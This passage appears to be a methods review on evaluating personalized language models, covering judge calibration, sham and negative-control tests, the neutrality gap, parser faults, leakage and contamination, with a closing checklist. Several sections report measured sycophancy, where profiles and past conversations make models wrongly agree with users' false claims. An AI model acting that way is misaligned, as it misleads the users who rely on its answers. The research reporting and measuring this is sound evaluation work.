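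The theorem protects against false credit but doesn't guarantee that the judge can detect personalization. A judge that gave every response a 6 would satisfy the theorem, yet even a perfectly personalized model would get no credit. The researchers therefore chose their judge by asking each candidate to score how well a response followed a style and, separately, how well it avoided that style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the two scores should add up to about 11 and move in opposite directions.

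They also applied the idea to the answers from the sham experiment, replacing each style score s with 11 − s at random half of the time. The average scores for all four kinds of answer then fell between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5. This confirms little beyond the arithmetic, because random flips would bring the average for any set of answers to about 5.5, including well-personalized ones.

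### What APM's scores mean

The main experiments used ten traits and ten styles, with one active trait per user. Each system saw two past requests from each of 1,000 test users. It had also learned from 4,000 training users and could look up their simulated ratings of different responses. Each result is a win–loss ratio, which is the number of users for whom the personalized response beat the non-personalized one divided by the number for whom it lost.

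| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalized | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, with example responses from similar users | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, with summaries of similar users' preferences | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Learned vector | 1.00 | not reported |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the right answer supplied (oracle) | 1.64 | 2.88 |

The non-personalized runs had win-to-loss ratios close to 1, as they should. In routing, a small classifier reads the user's past requests and predicts one style to follow or avoid, and the language model receives that prediction as an instruction. Routing's ratio of 1.79 means it won 64% of the comparisons that weren't ties, while retrieval's 1.17 means it won 54%. Even the oracle, which gets the user's strongest preference from the hidden rule, won only 74%. Short factual questions leave little room for style, and a generic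 answer sometimes matches a user's preference by chance.

Routing also improved with more evidence about the user, from 1.52 with one past request to 2.21 with four. A general bias in the judge would not produce that pattern. However, although routing matched style better, it lowered the larger model's accuracy by 14 percentage points on a test of age bias and by about 10 on a test of truthfulness.

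A high score shows that a system can recognize what kind of writer a user is and apply what similar writers liked. Spohn and colleagues say that a score above the baseline can only come from inferring the mapping from the user's conversation history, which is not quite right. The history contains only the user's requests, which reveal the trait but not the preference that the random rule attached to it. The systems learned that rule from the training users' ratings. Swapping in the history of another user with the same trait should therefore change nothing.

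The randomness also removes any link between traits and preferences, which are related in real people. People who write long messages may well prefer long answers, and a good assistant would guess so, but in APM that guess is right half the time and scores zero on average. The proof also applies to a model that reads the history carefully but has never seen ratings produced by the hidden rule. Such a model would average zero too, so a zero on APM doesn't show that an assistant ignores its users. A high score also isn't evidence that real users would like the answers. No real people took part, and one language model both wrote the users' requests and judged the responses.

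### Whether the evaluator knows the user

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 real user requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. They described each user with a seven-item profile: the frequency and type of their feedback, age, phone price, use of AI, stage of life, region and education. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile. A reward model trained on users' behaviour then compared the two answers, sometimes seeing the profile and sometimes not.

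The evaluator preferred the answer written with the profile in 37.5% of comparisons when it did not have the profile and in 45.2% when it did. The answers were the same in both cases, so the 7.7-point difference came entirely from giving the evaluator the profile.

As a control, the researchers showed the evaluator a scrambled profile, which removed 57% of the shift. The other 43%, about 3.3 points, remained, so a good part of the effect came from having any profile to read. The result only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user and not from the presence of a profile.

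Even with the true profile, the evaluator preferred the non-personalized answers overall, but the results varied widely between users. The evaluator preferred the personalized answer in 62.8% of comparisons for people who often give both positive and negative feedback and in 61.3% for people who mostly complain, but in only 39.5% for people who almost never give feedback. Length may explain part of the overall loss. Six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the evaluator liked them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven). The shorter answers may have left out useful content, or the evaluator may favour length.

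Hong and colleagues tested the evaluator more thoroughly than most. On 800 pairs of responses from the logs, they checked whether it could pick the one that the user had preferred:

| Evaluator | All pairs | Pairs that differ mainly in style |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, without profile | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Reward model, with profile | 81.9% | 76.0% |
| Human annotators | 82.7% | 80.7% |

General-purpose language models did much worse, at 55–65% without the profile, and 8 of the 18 did no better than guessing on style. In a placebo test, profile text with no content changed the reward model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven items changed it by 7.3 points. The reward model therefore responds to the profile's content. It may not always interpret that content correctly, since a stricter test of whether it used the user's technical skill in the right direction found no significant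 effect.

These profiles mostly describe group traits, such as age and phone price, rather than preferences. If the assistant and the evaluator both associate older users with simple answers, the evaluator will reward the assistant for giving one, whether or not this user wants it. A scrambled profile doesn't detect this problem, because scrambling removes correct stereotypes along with correct preferences. The 800 pairs offer some protection because they record what individual users preferred, but an evaluator can still raise its accuracy on them by using stereotypes that are right more than half the time.

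### Asking people instead

Human raters are an alternative to a model judge. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, three annotators studied real users' conversations and decided which facts about each user were relevant to a new request. Five language models then each wrote one answer with those facts and one without them. The annotators saw both answers in random order and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the generic answer) to 5 (strongly for the personalized one).

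The models had unusually good conditions, because people had already picked out the relevant facts. Even so, 54.6% of the personalized answers tied with or did worse than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization, compared with 3.41 to 4.02 from the model judges.

The judges' ratings correlated weakly with the human ratings, at 0.376 at best, but the annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other. If all raters agree equally well, a fourth person's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best judge, Llama-3.3-70B, came fairly close to that, but it also gave the highest ratings of all. A judge can therefore rank answers nearly as well as another person would and still greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalization.

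Part of the exaggeration came from explicit mentions of the user's attributes, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which barely affected the human ratings. The models that used such phrases most when writing also tended to score them higher when judging (a correlation of 0.90, but across only five models), so evaluators should avoid using the same model to write and to judge.

Agreement was much higher in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). Nine annotators made 419 judgments about which of two responses was more personalized and useful, and a model judge agreed with their majority verdict in 90% of cases. The task may have been easier because it included responses from small models before and after training for personalization, and the difference may often have been obvious. The annotators were also graduate students reading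 a profile of someone else. In both studies, the raters guessed what a stranger would like, so close agreement between judge and raters may only mean that they share an idea of what personalized text looks like. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the Language Interaction Lab's summary of its own three-annotator study, adds that averaging several raters removes the individual differences that personalization is meant to serve.

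Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested a system that reads a researcher's papers, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and then writes the report. In tests with simulated users, model judges preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones 91–95% of the time. But when five real researchers tried an early version, they liked about 60% of the suggestions of each type, personalized and generic.

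In a larger study, 21 researchers found 73% of the system's output satisfactory. Model judges could not predict the researchers' verdicts better than always guessing the most common one. That rule is hard to beat when most verdicts are positive, so the judges' predictions may still partly reflect users' satisfaction, but not well enough to replace asking users. Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalization at a major language-technology conference in 2025 included studies with real end users.

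Users can be misled too. Psychologists have known since 1949 that people rate a description more favourably if they believe it was written for them, even when everyone gets the same text. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies this finding to AI-generated predictions. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an adaptive AI was helping them with word puzzles. There was no AI, but these participants expected to do better and still held that belief after finishing the puzzles.

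A study with real users therefore needs a sham condition as much as a study with a model judge does. Marta could rate four answers to her question without knowing which is which: one written with her own history, one with another football fan's, one with no history, and one by a model told to act as if it knew her. If she rates the last as highly as the first, her ratings give no evidence that using her history improved the answer.

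## Testing on requests where the user's context should not matter

An evaluator can keep the user's own context, instead of giving the model a donor's history, and change the request to one that serves as a negative control outcome. For Marta, the football reader, the new request could be a question about how many players a team may field.

### Choosing items with a true effect of zero

Factual questions with a single answer are the easiest requests to justify including in this test. The evaluator compares the share of correct answers with and without the user's context. The evaluator should score only the answer, since a child and an engineer may reasonably want different explanations of the same fact.

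For reward models, the evaluator can use pairs of responses on which users agree. If nearly everyone prefers a clear summary to a garbled one, knowing who is choosing should not improve the prediction. Confirming this agreement requires many raters. If 80% of users would pick one response, five raters will be unanimous about 33% of the time, and twenty raters about 1%. Accuracy on these pairs may be close to 100% without the user's context, so the evaluator should also check whether the model's probabilities change with it.

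An evaluator who varies one attribute of a user can include decisions unrelated to that attribute, such as the colour of a phone case when the attribute is appetite for risk. These decisions are harder to justify as controls, because traits that seem unrelated may be correlated in real people.

Whether context matters depends on both the request and the particular fact about the user. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) grades each remembered fact against each request. A person who likes Sichuan food would ignore that preference when checking the weather, but might recall it when ordering dinner. A vegetarian ordering dinner would always recall being vegetarian. Only the weather example could serve as a negative control. *OP-Bench* (2026) builds such pairings by choosing topics outside the user's stored preferences and having a language model write questions about them.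 Automatic filters and light human checks then remove questions that call for personalization.

Drug-safety researchers set a higher standard. In one procedure that Bots and colleagues describe, a drug qualifies as a control for an outcome only if its label and the textbooks don't list that outcome as a side effect, large studies have not found it to be one, and no similar drug has that side effect. For a personalized model, evaluators could write down in advance why the right answer to each item is the same for every user in the test, and have someone who has not seen the model's outputs check the reasons.

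The suspected bias must also be able to affect the item's score. If the judge that scores the main responses tends to reward a personal tone, arithmetic questions marked by exact match cannot reveal that bias. The evaluator would need open-ended factual requests scored by the same judge.

### Irrelevant personalization in PRISK

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built PRISK, a benchmark that includes a test of this kind. They rewrote questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge as everyday messages, and added factual questions from ten domains. Thirteen models answered with no context, with a profile of ten attributes, with memories of earlier conversations, or with both. The memories were related to the question but did not help answer it. For example, a question about the causes of the French Revolution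 came with a memory that the user had enjoyed the food in Paris.

A judge scored how well each answer avoided unnecessary references to the user, from 0 (many) to 100 (none):

| Model | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.3 | 100 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 100 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 91.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.5 | 99.3 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 98.6 | 21.5 |
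| Average of all 13 models | 51 | 95 | 54 |

In one low-scoring answer, a model correctly explained gross domestic product, then told a retired police officer that it resembles crime statistics. Without context, every model scored at least 99.4, as expected, since the models had nothing about the user to mention. The high scores with memories may be partly due to a separate step that first decided from the question alone whether to look up memories. The models may often have received none.

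Accuracy is a cleaner outcome because it could have moved in either direction. It fell by up to 4.3% with a profile, but no condition added impersonal text of the same length, so the longer prompt could have caused the loss rather than the personal information.

Counting mentions also misses context that influences a response without being mentioned. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro first consider whether it needed the context, its score with both kinds of context rose from 21.5 to 81.0, but its score for resisting sycophancy (agreeing with users when it shouldn't) rose only from 0.4 to 21.0.

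### When the context turns out to matter

The user's context may reasonably matter in some of the PRISK items where it is supposed to be irrelevant. In one, a user who feels insecure about their spoken English asks for a professional email requesting a meeting. Many different emails would be acceptable, and this user might well prefer one that suggests settling the matter in writing.

An evaluator who discovers after the test that the user's context could legitimately affect an item should not simply drop it, since removing items because the model failed on them makes a pass more likely. It is better to report the planned analysis in full, ask raters who have not seen the model's answers to identify all such items, and then report the results again without them.

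*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing a user as risk-seeking changed a model's choices about style and communication. The researchers excluded food and drink from the main analysis from the start because thrill-seekers may have different tastes there. On the remaining items, the description moved ratings away from the middle of a seven-point scale 99% of the time. Describing the user as punctual or detail-oriented did so only 12% of the time, so the effect depended on the description. The difference never fell below 87 percentage points, even when the researchers put the food and drink items back in.

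### The neutrality gap

Ren and colleagues study user simulation, in which a language model makes choices on behalf of a described person. Researchers change one attribute in the description and treat any change in the model's behaviour as the effect of that attribute. This works only if the other attributes stay fixed.

In a typical item, the user chooses between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and one muted pewter. The user is described as either risk-seeking or cautious. The description also either leaves out colour, gives a preference ("strongly prefers muted, understated finishes"), or states that the user has no consistent leaning. A separate question about risk, such as choosing between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales, checks that the model still uses the risk description.

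The shift on a colour question is

S = |P(vivid, if risk-seeking) − P(vivid, if cautious)|

and the researchers count it as a failure if it exceeds 0.15. A neutral user does not have to choose each colour half the time. A model that picks tangerine 70% of the time for both users passes, but one that picks it 60% of the time for one and 40% for the other fails.

Zero is the right answer because the description says the user has no colour preference, so guessing that a risk-taker likes bright colours would contradict it. If the description left colour out, that guess might be reasonable, and some research does link personality to how much people care about design when they shop.

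| What the description says about the unrelated taste | Failures in 477 simulated decisions | Failures on 160 newly written items |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | 0–3.6% | 0–0.3% |
| No preference | 37.7–76.3% | 51–81% |

The ranges cover five models in each test. Ren and colleagues call the difference between the two rows the neutrality gap. The new items are stronger evidence than the simulated decisions because the simulated decisions reuse only 40 question texts. The effect also varied with the attributes. When models chose between equally saturated red and blue, two almost never failed and two others failed on more than four-fifths of the items. These tests used open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

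The models followed the descriptions well in other respects. When neutrality was stated, the risk description kept almost its full effect on risk questions. In 515 of 800 comparisons on the new items, the models reported with at least 90% accuracy that the user had no preference, but still shifted their choices by more than 0.15.

A test with a stated preference misses the problem because the model can pass by picking the option named in the description. Experiments on the models' internal computations suggest that the risk description still has an influence, but the stated preference outweighs it. For the same reason, Marta's app giving her short answers because her profile specifies them doesn't show that it ignores her profile when she asks about something else.

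This can distort a study's main result. In another experiment, simulated users with no colour preference chose between a volatile and a stable fund, each with a randomly coloured brochure. Averaged over five models, risk-seeking users chose the volatile fund 95.0 percentage points more often than cautious users when its brochure was vivid, but only 69.5 points more often when it was muted. Three models showed large differences between vivid and muted brochures, and the other two showed almost none or a slight one in the opposite direction.

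Ren and colleagues reduced the shifts by 72–88% by preventing the models from reading the risk description while comparing the options. This did not solve the problem, because it also removed about 97% of the description's effect on risk questions.

### Changing one attribute without a known zero

Other studies also change one attribute at a time but include no items on which the effect should be zero. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), changing only a simulated person's age moved the distribution of preferences by 0.33, on a measure where 0 means no change. Switching between a regional airport and a hub moved it by 0.31. People of different ages may really want different things, so the age effect, though it looks large, does not by itself show that the model misused the attribute.

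In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona had identical instructions, but some showed the platform a different age, gender or location. On average, these changes had little effect on what the platform recommended. Within individual personas, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would produce, and the same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another.

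An average over neutral items can hide effects in the same way, so an evaluator should also report the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction. Random variation makes that figure positive even when there is no effect, so the evaluator should compare it with repeated runs on unchanged context. In the X audit, about half of the significant persona-level effects would be expected by chance, and the count doesn't show which ones. The audit also held the accounts' instructions fixed, but once two accounts saw different posts, they could react differently and then receive even more different recommendations.

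### The right identity or any identity text

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether a user's context makes models agree when they shouldn't. The truth of a factual claim does not depend on who makes it, so the user's identity should not affect whether the model corrects it. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users, each containing a claim, and measured how often 14 models wrongly agreed with it.

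The experiment had 13 conditions. In three, the model received no earlier conversation and either no profile, the user's own one-paragraph profile, or the profile of a very different person. The other ten combined each of five kinds of earlier conversation with either no profile or the user's own. The conversations were about 32,000 tokens long. The table gives changes in the rate of wrongful agreement in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

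| Earlier conversation | Effect of the conversation alone | Further effect of adding the user's own profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | +7.0 (6.5 to 7.4) |
| Mathematics, science and coding | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.1) | +3.9 (3.5 to 4.3) |
| The user's own | +1.7 (1.3 to 2.1) | +1.8 (1.5 to 2.2) |
| A very different person's | +2.2 (1.8 to 2.6) | +2.8 (2.4 to 3.2) |
| About half the user's own, the rest technical | +2.6 (2.2 to 2.9) | +1.8 (1.5 to 2.1) |
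| About a tenth the user's own, the rest technical | +2.4 (2.0 to 2.7) | +2.0 (1.6 to 2.3) |

With no earlier conversation, the wrong profile changed the rate by only 0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.8). The right profile therefore raised it by 6.6 points more than the wrong one, so the effect does not come from identity text in general. But another person's conversation raised agreement by 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) more than the user's own did. Most of the effect of conversations must therefore come from something that personal conversations have in common, perhaps their social tone.

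The researchers wrote each message for a particular persona and chose the wrong profile to be as different as possible, so the right profile also fits the message better. This limits the profile result, and the same limit applies to random donors. Testing the profile of someone with a similar job and politics would show how much of the 6.6 points depends on the individual.

A profile can also legitimately affect some answers. For example, if a user claims to be good at their job, a profile describing their training may support the claim. On factual claims alone, where this is less of a concern, the right profile still raised wrongful agreement by 5.2 points. The increase across the 14 models ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

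Wang and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. They took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles led to a sycophantic answer. The researchers interpreted this as a general tendency rather than a response to particular users. But they had selected for sycophantic answers, and many of the questions might produce them without any profile. In another PRISK test, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with users who were clearly at fault 67.5% of the time when it had no profile. The 57.8% figure therefore doesn't show that any profile will cause sycophancy. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, so the profile's content clearly mattered.

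### Subtracting the effect on neutral items

If the context does affect neutral items, that effect can be subtracted from the main result only if it is the same size in both. Suppose Marta's history raises her app's accuracy from 60% to 70% on pairs of summaries where tastes differ, and from 80% to 84% on pairs where everyone agrees. The 4-point gain cannot come from her individual taste. Perhaps the model learns from her articles what a good summary looks like. If this also adds 4 points where tastes differ, 10 − 4 = 6 points remain for her preferences.

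Let τ be the true effect of her preferences, and let b_R and b_N be the bias on relevant and neutral items. The subtraction gives

(τ + b_R) − b_N = τ + (b_R − b_N)

which equals τ only if the two biases are equal. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* describes the same calculation for drugs. Researchers measure the apparent effect in a period before anyone took the drug and subtract it from the later effect, assuming that hidden differences between patients matter equally in both periods. Penning de Vries and Groenwold consider equal bias probably unrealistic in general, especially when the two outcomes use different scales.

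Even with one measure, the estimated effect of her preferences depends on the scale. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a percentage point is a larger change at 80% than at 60%. The gain on this scale is 0.44 for relevant pairs and 0.27 for neutral pairs. The difference of 0.17 would raise accuracy from 60% to about 64%, so her preferences account for about 4 points instead of 6. Nothing in the data shows which scale makes the biases equal.

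The subtraction also adds uncertainty. If each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points and the two are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. An evaluator can also vary the assumed bias on relevant pairs to show how much it affects the estimate. If that bias is between half and twice the bias on neutral pairs, the estimate ranges from 8 points down to 2, before allowing for sampling error.

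The correction is riskiest when the context makes neutral answers worse, as the profiles did in PRISK. If Marta's history had lowered accuracy on neutral pairs by 4 points, subtracting that change would attribute 14 points to her preferences, more than the app gained. That figure would be correct only if the history distracted the model equally on the relevant pairs, where the history also contained useful information.

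## Faults in the evaluation that imitate or hide personalization

A fault in the code or the data can also cause a swap gap. In published experiments, such faults have moved scores by several points, as much as many of the personalization effects researchers were trying to measure.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

An evaluation uses a program called a parser to turn a model's text into a label or number that can be scored. Romanova and colleagues found that a parser fault in an early version of their evaluation, which kept no count of unreadable answers, lowered one model's score but not another's. The model that received the user's vectors only at the start of the input scored 0.730 before they audited the parser and 0.775 on the same items afterward. The second model, which also received the vectors inside the network, scored 0.8375 both times. The fault had therefore widened the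 second model's lead from 6.25 points to 10.75.

Macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common categories equal weight, was a better clue to the fault than accuracy. It rose from 0.212 before the audit to 0.498 after. The low first score had made the model look as if it knew little beyond the most common categories. The audited parser accepts an answer only if the whole text matches a label, and the researchers report the share of valid answers for every condition. Searching for the right label anywhere in the text would inflate scores, because a model that listed several labels could get credit for a guess.

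Unreadable answers that are scored as wrong can produce a swap gap without any personalization. Suppose 80% of the readable answers from Marta's app are right, whoever's history it gets. If 99% of its answers are readable with her history and 90% with a stranger's, its accuracy is 79.2% with hers and 72% with the stranger's, a 7.2-point gap that comes entirely from format.

Unusable answers can imitate personalization. Romanova and colleagues asked an untrained model to predict product ratings, with user histories supplied as text. The average error was 0.745 with no history, 1.032 with the user's own and 1.574 with a random user's, an apparent swap gap of 0.54 rating points. But for numeric answers on the 1–5 scale, the error stayed between 0.666 and 0.719, so the quality of usable predictions could account for at most about 0.05 points of the gap. The share of numeric answers fell from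 97.3% to about 90%, which can't explain the whole increase in error. Even an error of 4 on every non-numeric answer would give an average of only about 1.05, so some of the numbers must also have been off the scale.

Formatting errors cannot account for the 10-point gap in the main news-categorization result, because at least 99.6% of answers were valid on average in every condition.

### Choosing a rule for invalid answers

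Gupta kept all 2,800 model responses in his rating audit, including 35 that did not finish normally and 115 that broke the required format. On MovieLens, Phi-4 gave invalid responses for 59 of 200 users when it had no history, but for only one user when it had the true history and one when it had the shuffled ratings. Gupta replaced each invalid response with a prediction of 3 for every item, a rule he had fixed in advance.

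The table shows how other rules would have changed the apparent benefit of the history for Phi on MovieLens. The first two rows use Gupta's figures. The last two are estimates that assume the users with invalid responses were typical.

| Rule for invalid responses | Error, no history | Error, full history | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 3 for every item | 0.986 | 0.921 | 0.065 |
| Leave them out | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.064 |
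| Predict the user's mean rating | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.021 |
| Count an error of 4 on every item | 1.874 | 0.936 | 0.938 |

The first two rules agree only because the valid answers Phi gave without a history were about as accurate as always predicting 3. Using the user's mean leaks information from the history into the no-history condition. The heavy penalty makes a formatting problem look like a very large gain from personalization.

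Replacing invalid responses with a prediction of 3 can also improve a model's score. Qwen's error on Coat without a history was 1.694, but always predicting 3 gives an error of 1.236, so Qwen would have scored better if all its responses had been invalid. Leaving out invalid responses avoids this problem, but each condition may then cover different users.

Gupta therefore also compared conditions using only the users with valid responses in both. For Phi on Coat, this left 168 users and raised the effect of shuffling the ratings from 0.205 to 0.220, so the conclusion held. For Phi on MovieLens, the ordinary 95% interval narrowly excluded zero with all users, but included it when restricted to users with valid responses in both conditions (−0.001 to 0.055). These users may be unusual, so an evaluator should report both analyses and the failures in each condition. Retrying only the failed requests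 is risky because it gives the less reliable condition more attempts.

### Context that never reaches the model

Sometimes the evaluation supplies a user's context, but the model receives only part of it or cannot learn from it. While developing his audit, Gupta found that, by default, the memory tool Mem0 limits how many stored memories it lists. He raised the limit and checked that the number exported matched the number stored. Otherwise, the export could have left out some users' memories without an error message, making Mem0 look worse.

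A part of the network can also fail to train. In Romanova and colleagues' second model, an extra branch reads the user's vectors and adds its result to the network's internal state h:

h′ = h + tanh(α) · W · c

Here, c is what the branch has read, W is a matrix called the output projection, and α is a gate that controls how much of the result gets through. Developers often start either the gate or the projection at zero, so that the new branch does not disturb the network at first. Starting both at zero prevents the branch from ever learning:

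- The gradient for W, which tells training how to change it, contains the factor tanh(α), which is zero.
- The gradient for α contains the factor W · c, which is also zero.
- Everything that produces c gets its gradient through both factors, so it cannot change either.

If only one of the branch's two components starts at zero, the other lets a gradient through and the branch begins to learn. The researchers tried all four combinations on a small model, with three seeds each. Accuracy averaged 0.480 when both started at zero, compared with 0.677 to 0.726 for the other combinations. The three runs with both at zero scored 0.277, 0.607 and 0.557. A developer who saw only the 0.607 might not notice the dead branch, because the model was still learning from the user's vectors at the start of its input.

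Logging the gradient and the gate during training can show whether a branch is dead. Near the end of one run, both were exactly zero in the dead branch, while the gradient norms in the other combinations were between 2.1 and 7.4. An evaluator could also change the history given to that branch alone and check whether the output changes.

The share of attention that goes to the user's vectors is a poor substitute for this test, because adding identical copies of a vector raises their total share automatically. In another design, a zero starting value kept all the vectors identical throughout training. Increasing their number from 2 to 32 raised the attention they received from 0.191 to 0.296, but raised accuracy only from 0.641 to 0.645.

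Too little training can also hide a model's sensitivity to the history. A model with 0.5 billion parameters lost almost nothing from any swap after 600 training steps at a higher learning rate. After the full recipe of 6,000 steps, it lost 12.8 points when given a random donor's history.

### Data that gives away the answer

If the same people appear in training and testing, the model may have learned their usual answers, which is why the earlier tests separated seen from unseen users. In the news task, a lookup that gave each user's most frequent answer from the training data scored 0.675 without reading the article or the history, compared with 0.476 for always giving the most common category.

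A copy of the test item in the user's history is especially misleading because it contains the answer, which a donor's history usually lacks. The resulting swap gap looks exactly like personalization. Romanova and colleagues found only one exact copy among 1,605 requests. Removing near-duplicates made no real difference to the gap with similar users, but it lowered the smaller advantage over composite histories from 1.2 to 0.8 points, so near-duplicates may explain a little of that advantage.

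Test data can also contain copies of training items. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found that duplicates in ordinary tables of data raised AUC by up to 4.8 points. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper also tested replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated partly from test data. This added 9.8 points on one dataset and nothing on another, where the model was already nearly perfect. Calculating a user's average rating before setting aside the test ratings is the same mistake, with the user as the category. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that rescaling variables using the full dataset had almost no effect, so an evaluator with limited time should look for copied items and leaked answers first.

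A donor's history can also hint at the answer if an evaluator chooses its articles from the category that is correct for the test request. This can hide a real advantage of the user's own history, while avoiding that category would inflate the advantage. Romanova and colleagues matched donor articles to the categories in the user's history, without using the correct answer to the request.

The selection of histories can also leak the answer into a benchmark. Yang and colleagues chose history records by the category of the search query, not the category of the purchase. But they had chosen the query by finding the shopper's earliest search that matched the purchase, so some information about the answer still entered the benchmark. This leak would help a model given any history, so it does not by itself explain the benefit of the shopper's own history.

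### Benchmarks memorized before the test

A personalized model's pretraining data may have included the benchmark. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, trained a language model on a tenth of a benchmark's records, including test records, mixed with six times as much data from other domains. They built each of seven recommenders on both the clean and the contaminated model and tested them on films and books. With contamination, AUC rose by 4–7% in six of the 14 comparisons and fell by 3–13% in the other eight. On books, one method went from 10 points behind another to 2.6 points ahead.

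The researchers attribute the losses to the unrelated data. A contaminated model can therefore get an ordinary score, and contamination can change which method looks best.

Memorization can shrink or widen the gap in a swap test, depending on what the model memorized. If it has memorized which answer goes with which request, it will do well with any history, leaving less room for a gap. If it has memorized a user's whole record, the real history can prompt it to recall the answer, and the gap will be too large. Yang and colleagues compared results with no history, a stranger's history and the shopper's own. This is good evidence that the first kind of memorization didn't produce their gain. It can't rule out the second kind, but that is unlikely because their records came from a platform's internal logs. Gupta removed film titles from his prompts, but he notes that both of his datasets are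 public and that removing the titles does not eliminate the risk.

An evaluator can check written answers for memorized text by searching for word sequences that also occur in the held-out text. *Beyond Recall* (2026) did this for 60 answers whose scores had jumped when the model received a description of the person. The longest shared sequence was four tokens, and only nine answers shared a notable sequence. In six, the phrase also appeared in the facts supplied to the model. In two, the phrase was specific to the person and absent from those facts, so the model had probably recalled it from a published autobiography. This search finds copied wording but would miss a memorized fact that the model paraphrased.

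### The preprocessing error in LoRe

The code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list. Converting the list to text added square brackets, quotation marks and commas to the rejected response, so a model could identify the chosen response without learning anything about preferences. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports that accuracy on held-out choices was about 98% with this error and 59% after it was corrected, the same as the pretrained reward model's. The researchers also discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response, which the old code had represented as an empty pair of brackets.

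Holding out choices or users does not reveal this error, because the brackets are in the test data too. An other-user control, which was not run, could have raised suspicion, because every user's weights would favour the response without brackets. Reading a few pairs exactly as the model receives them would reveal the cause, as would testing a rule that picks the response with fewer brackets.

It is less clear how the error produced the published results. LoRe's published accuracy on PRISM was 71%, not 98%, and the global model, which should also have learned to spot the brackets, scored lower. RBD's developers base their explanation of the inflated figures on private correspondence with LoRe's developers.

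Because of a second error, the same code loaded the pretrained reward model without its final scoring layer and used part of an internal layer as the reward direction instead. An evaluator can catch this by checking that a pretrained baseline reproduces its known scores before comparing anything with it.

### Choices that favour one result

On the news task, reporting only the random donor would have shown an advantage of 10.1 points, when the advantage over the closest composites was about one point. A single seed can mislead in either direction. Romanova and colleagues ran three seeds, and the one they used for several single-run comparisons gave the smallest gap against every type of donor. On the rating task, one run gave the same rating to 1,596 of 1,605 items. This was a training failure, but it would have looked like a complete lack of personalization if it had been the only run. When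 RBD's developers tuned their method, changing only the random starting values moved validation accuracy by about 3 points, while the settings they were comparing differed by about 0.1 points, so they gave every setting the same starting values.

Which model scores higher can depend on the measure. In Yang and colleagues' shopping benchmark, a specialized recommender called UniSAR and GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased product first about equally often (25.9% and 25.6% of the time), but GPT-5.2 ranked it in the top five 78.3% of the time and UniSAR only 59.2%. The choice of competing products matters even more. When random products replaced the others the shopper had viewed, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchase first 95.9% of the time, because most of the random products were irrelevant to the search.

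### The order of the checks

Romanova and colleagues also recommend checking first for users who appear in both training and test data, and leaving duplicates until near the end. But it is better to look for duplicates at the start, because removing them later may mean retraining the model.

1. Split the data by user, and keep all responses to the same prompt on one side of the split. Do this before calculating any profile or average, then remove copies of test items from the histories and the training data.
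2. Read several complete inputs exactly as the model receives them, and check that no history has lost records. Try to predict the answers from length and punctuation alone.
3. Score the simplest baselines, such as the most common answer and each user's most frequent training answer, and confirm that any pretrained baseline reproduces its known scores.
4. Fix the donors, measures, seeds and rule for invalid answers before looking at any results. Do not use the correct answers to choose donors or histories.
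5. Train the personalized model and the no-history model with the same recipe, and log the gradients in every part that reads user context.
6. Count invalid answers separately for each condition and read a sample of them. If the rates differ, find out why before interpreting a swap.
7. Plant preferences of several strengths and confirm that the whole evaluation detects them.
8. Compare no history, a stranger's history and the user's own to look for memorized answers, and search written responses for held-out text.
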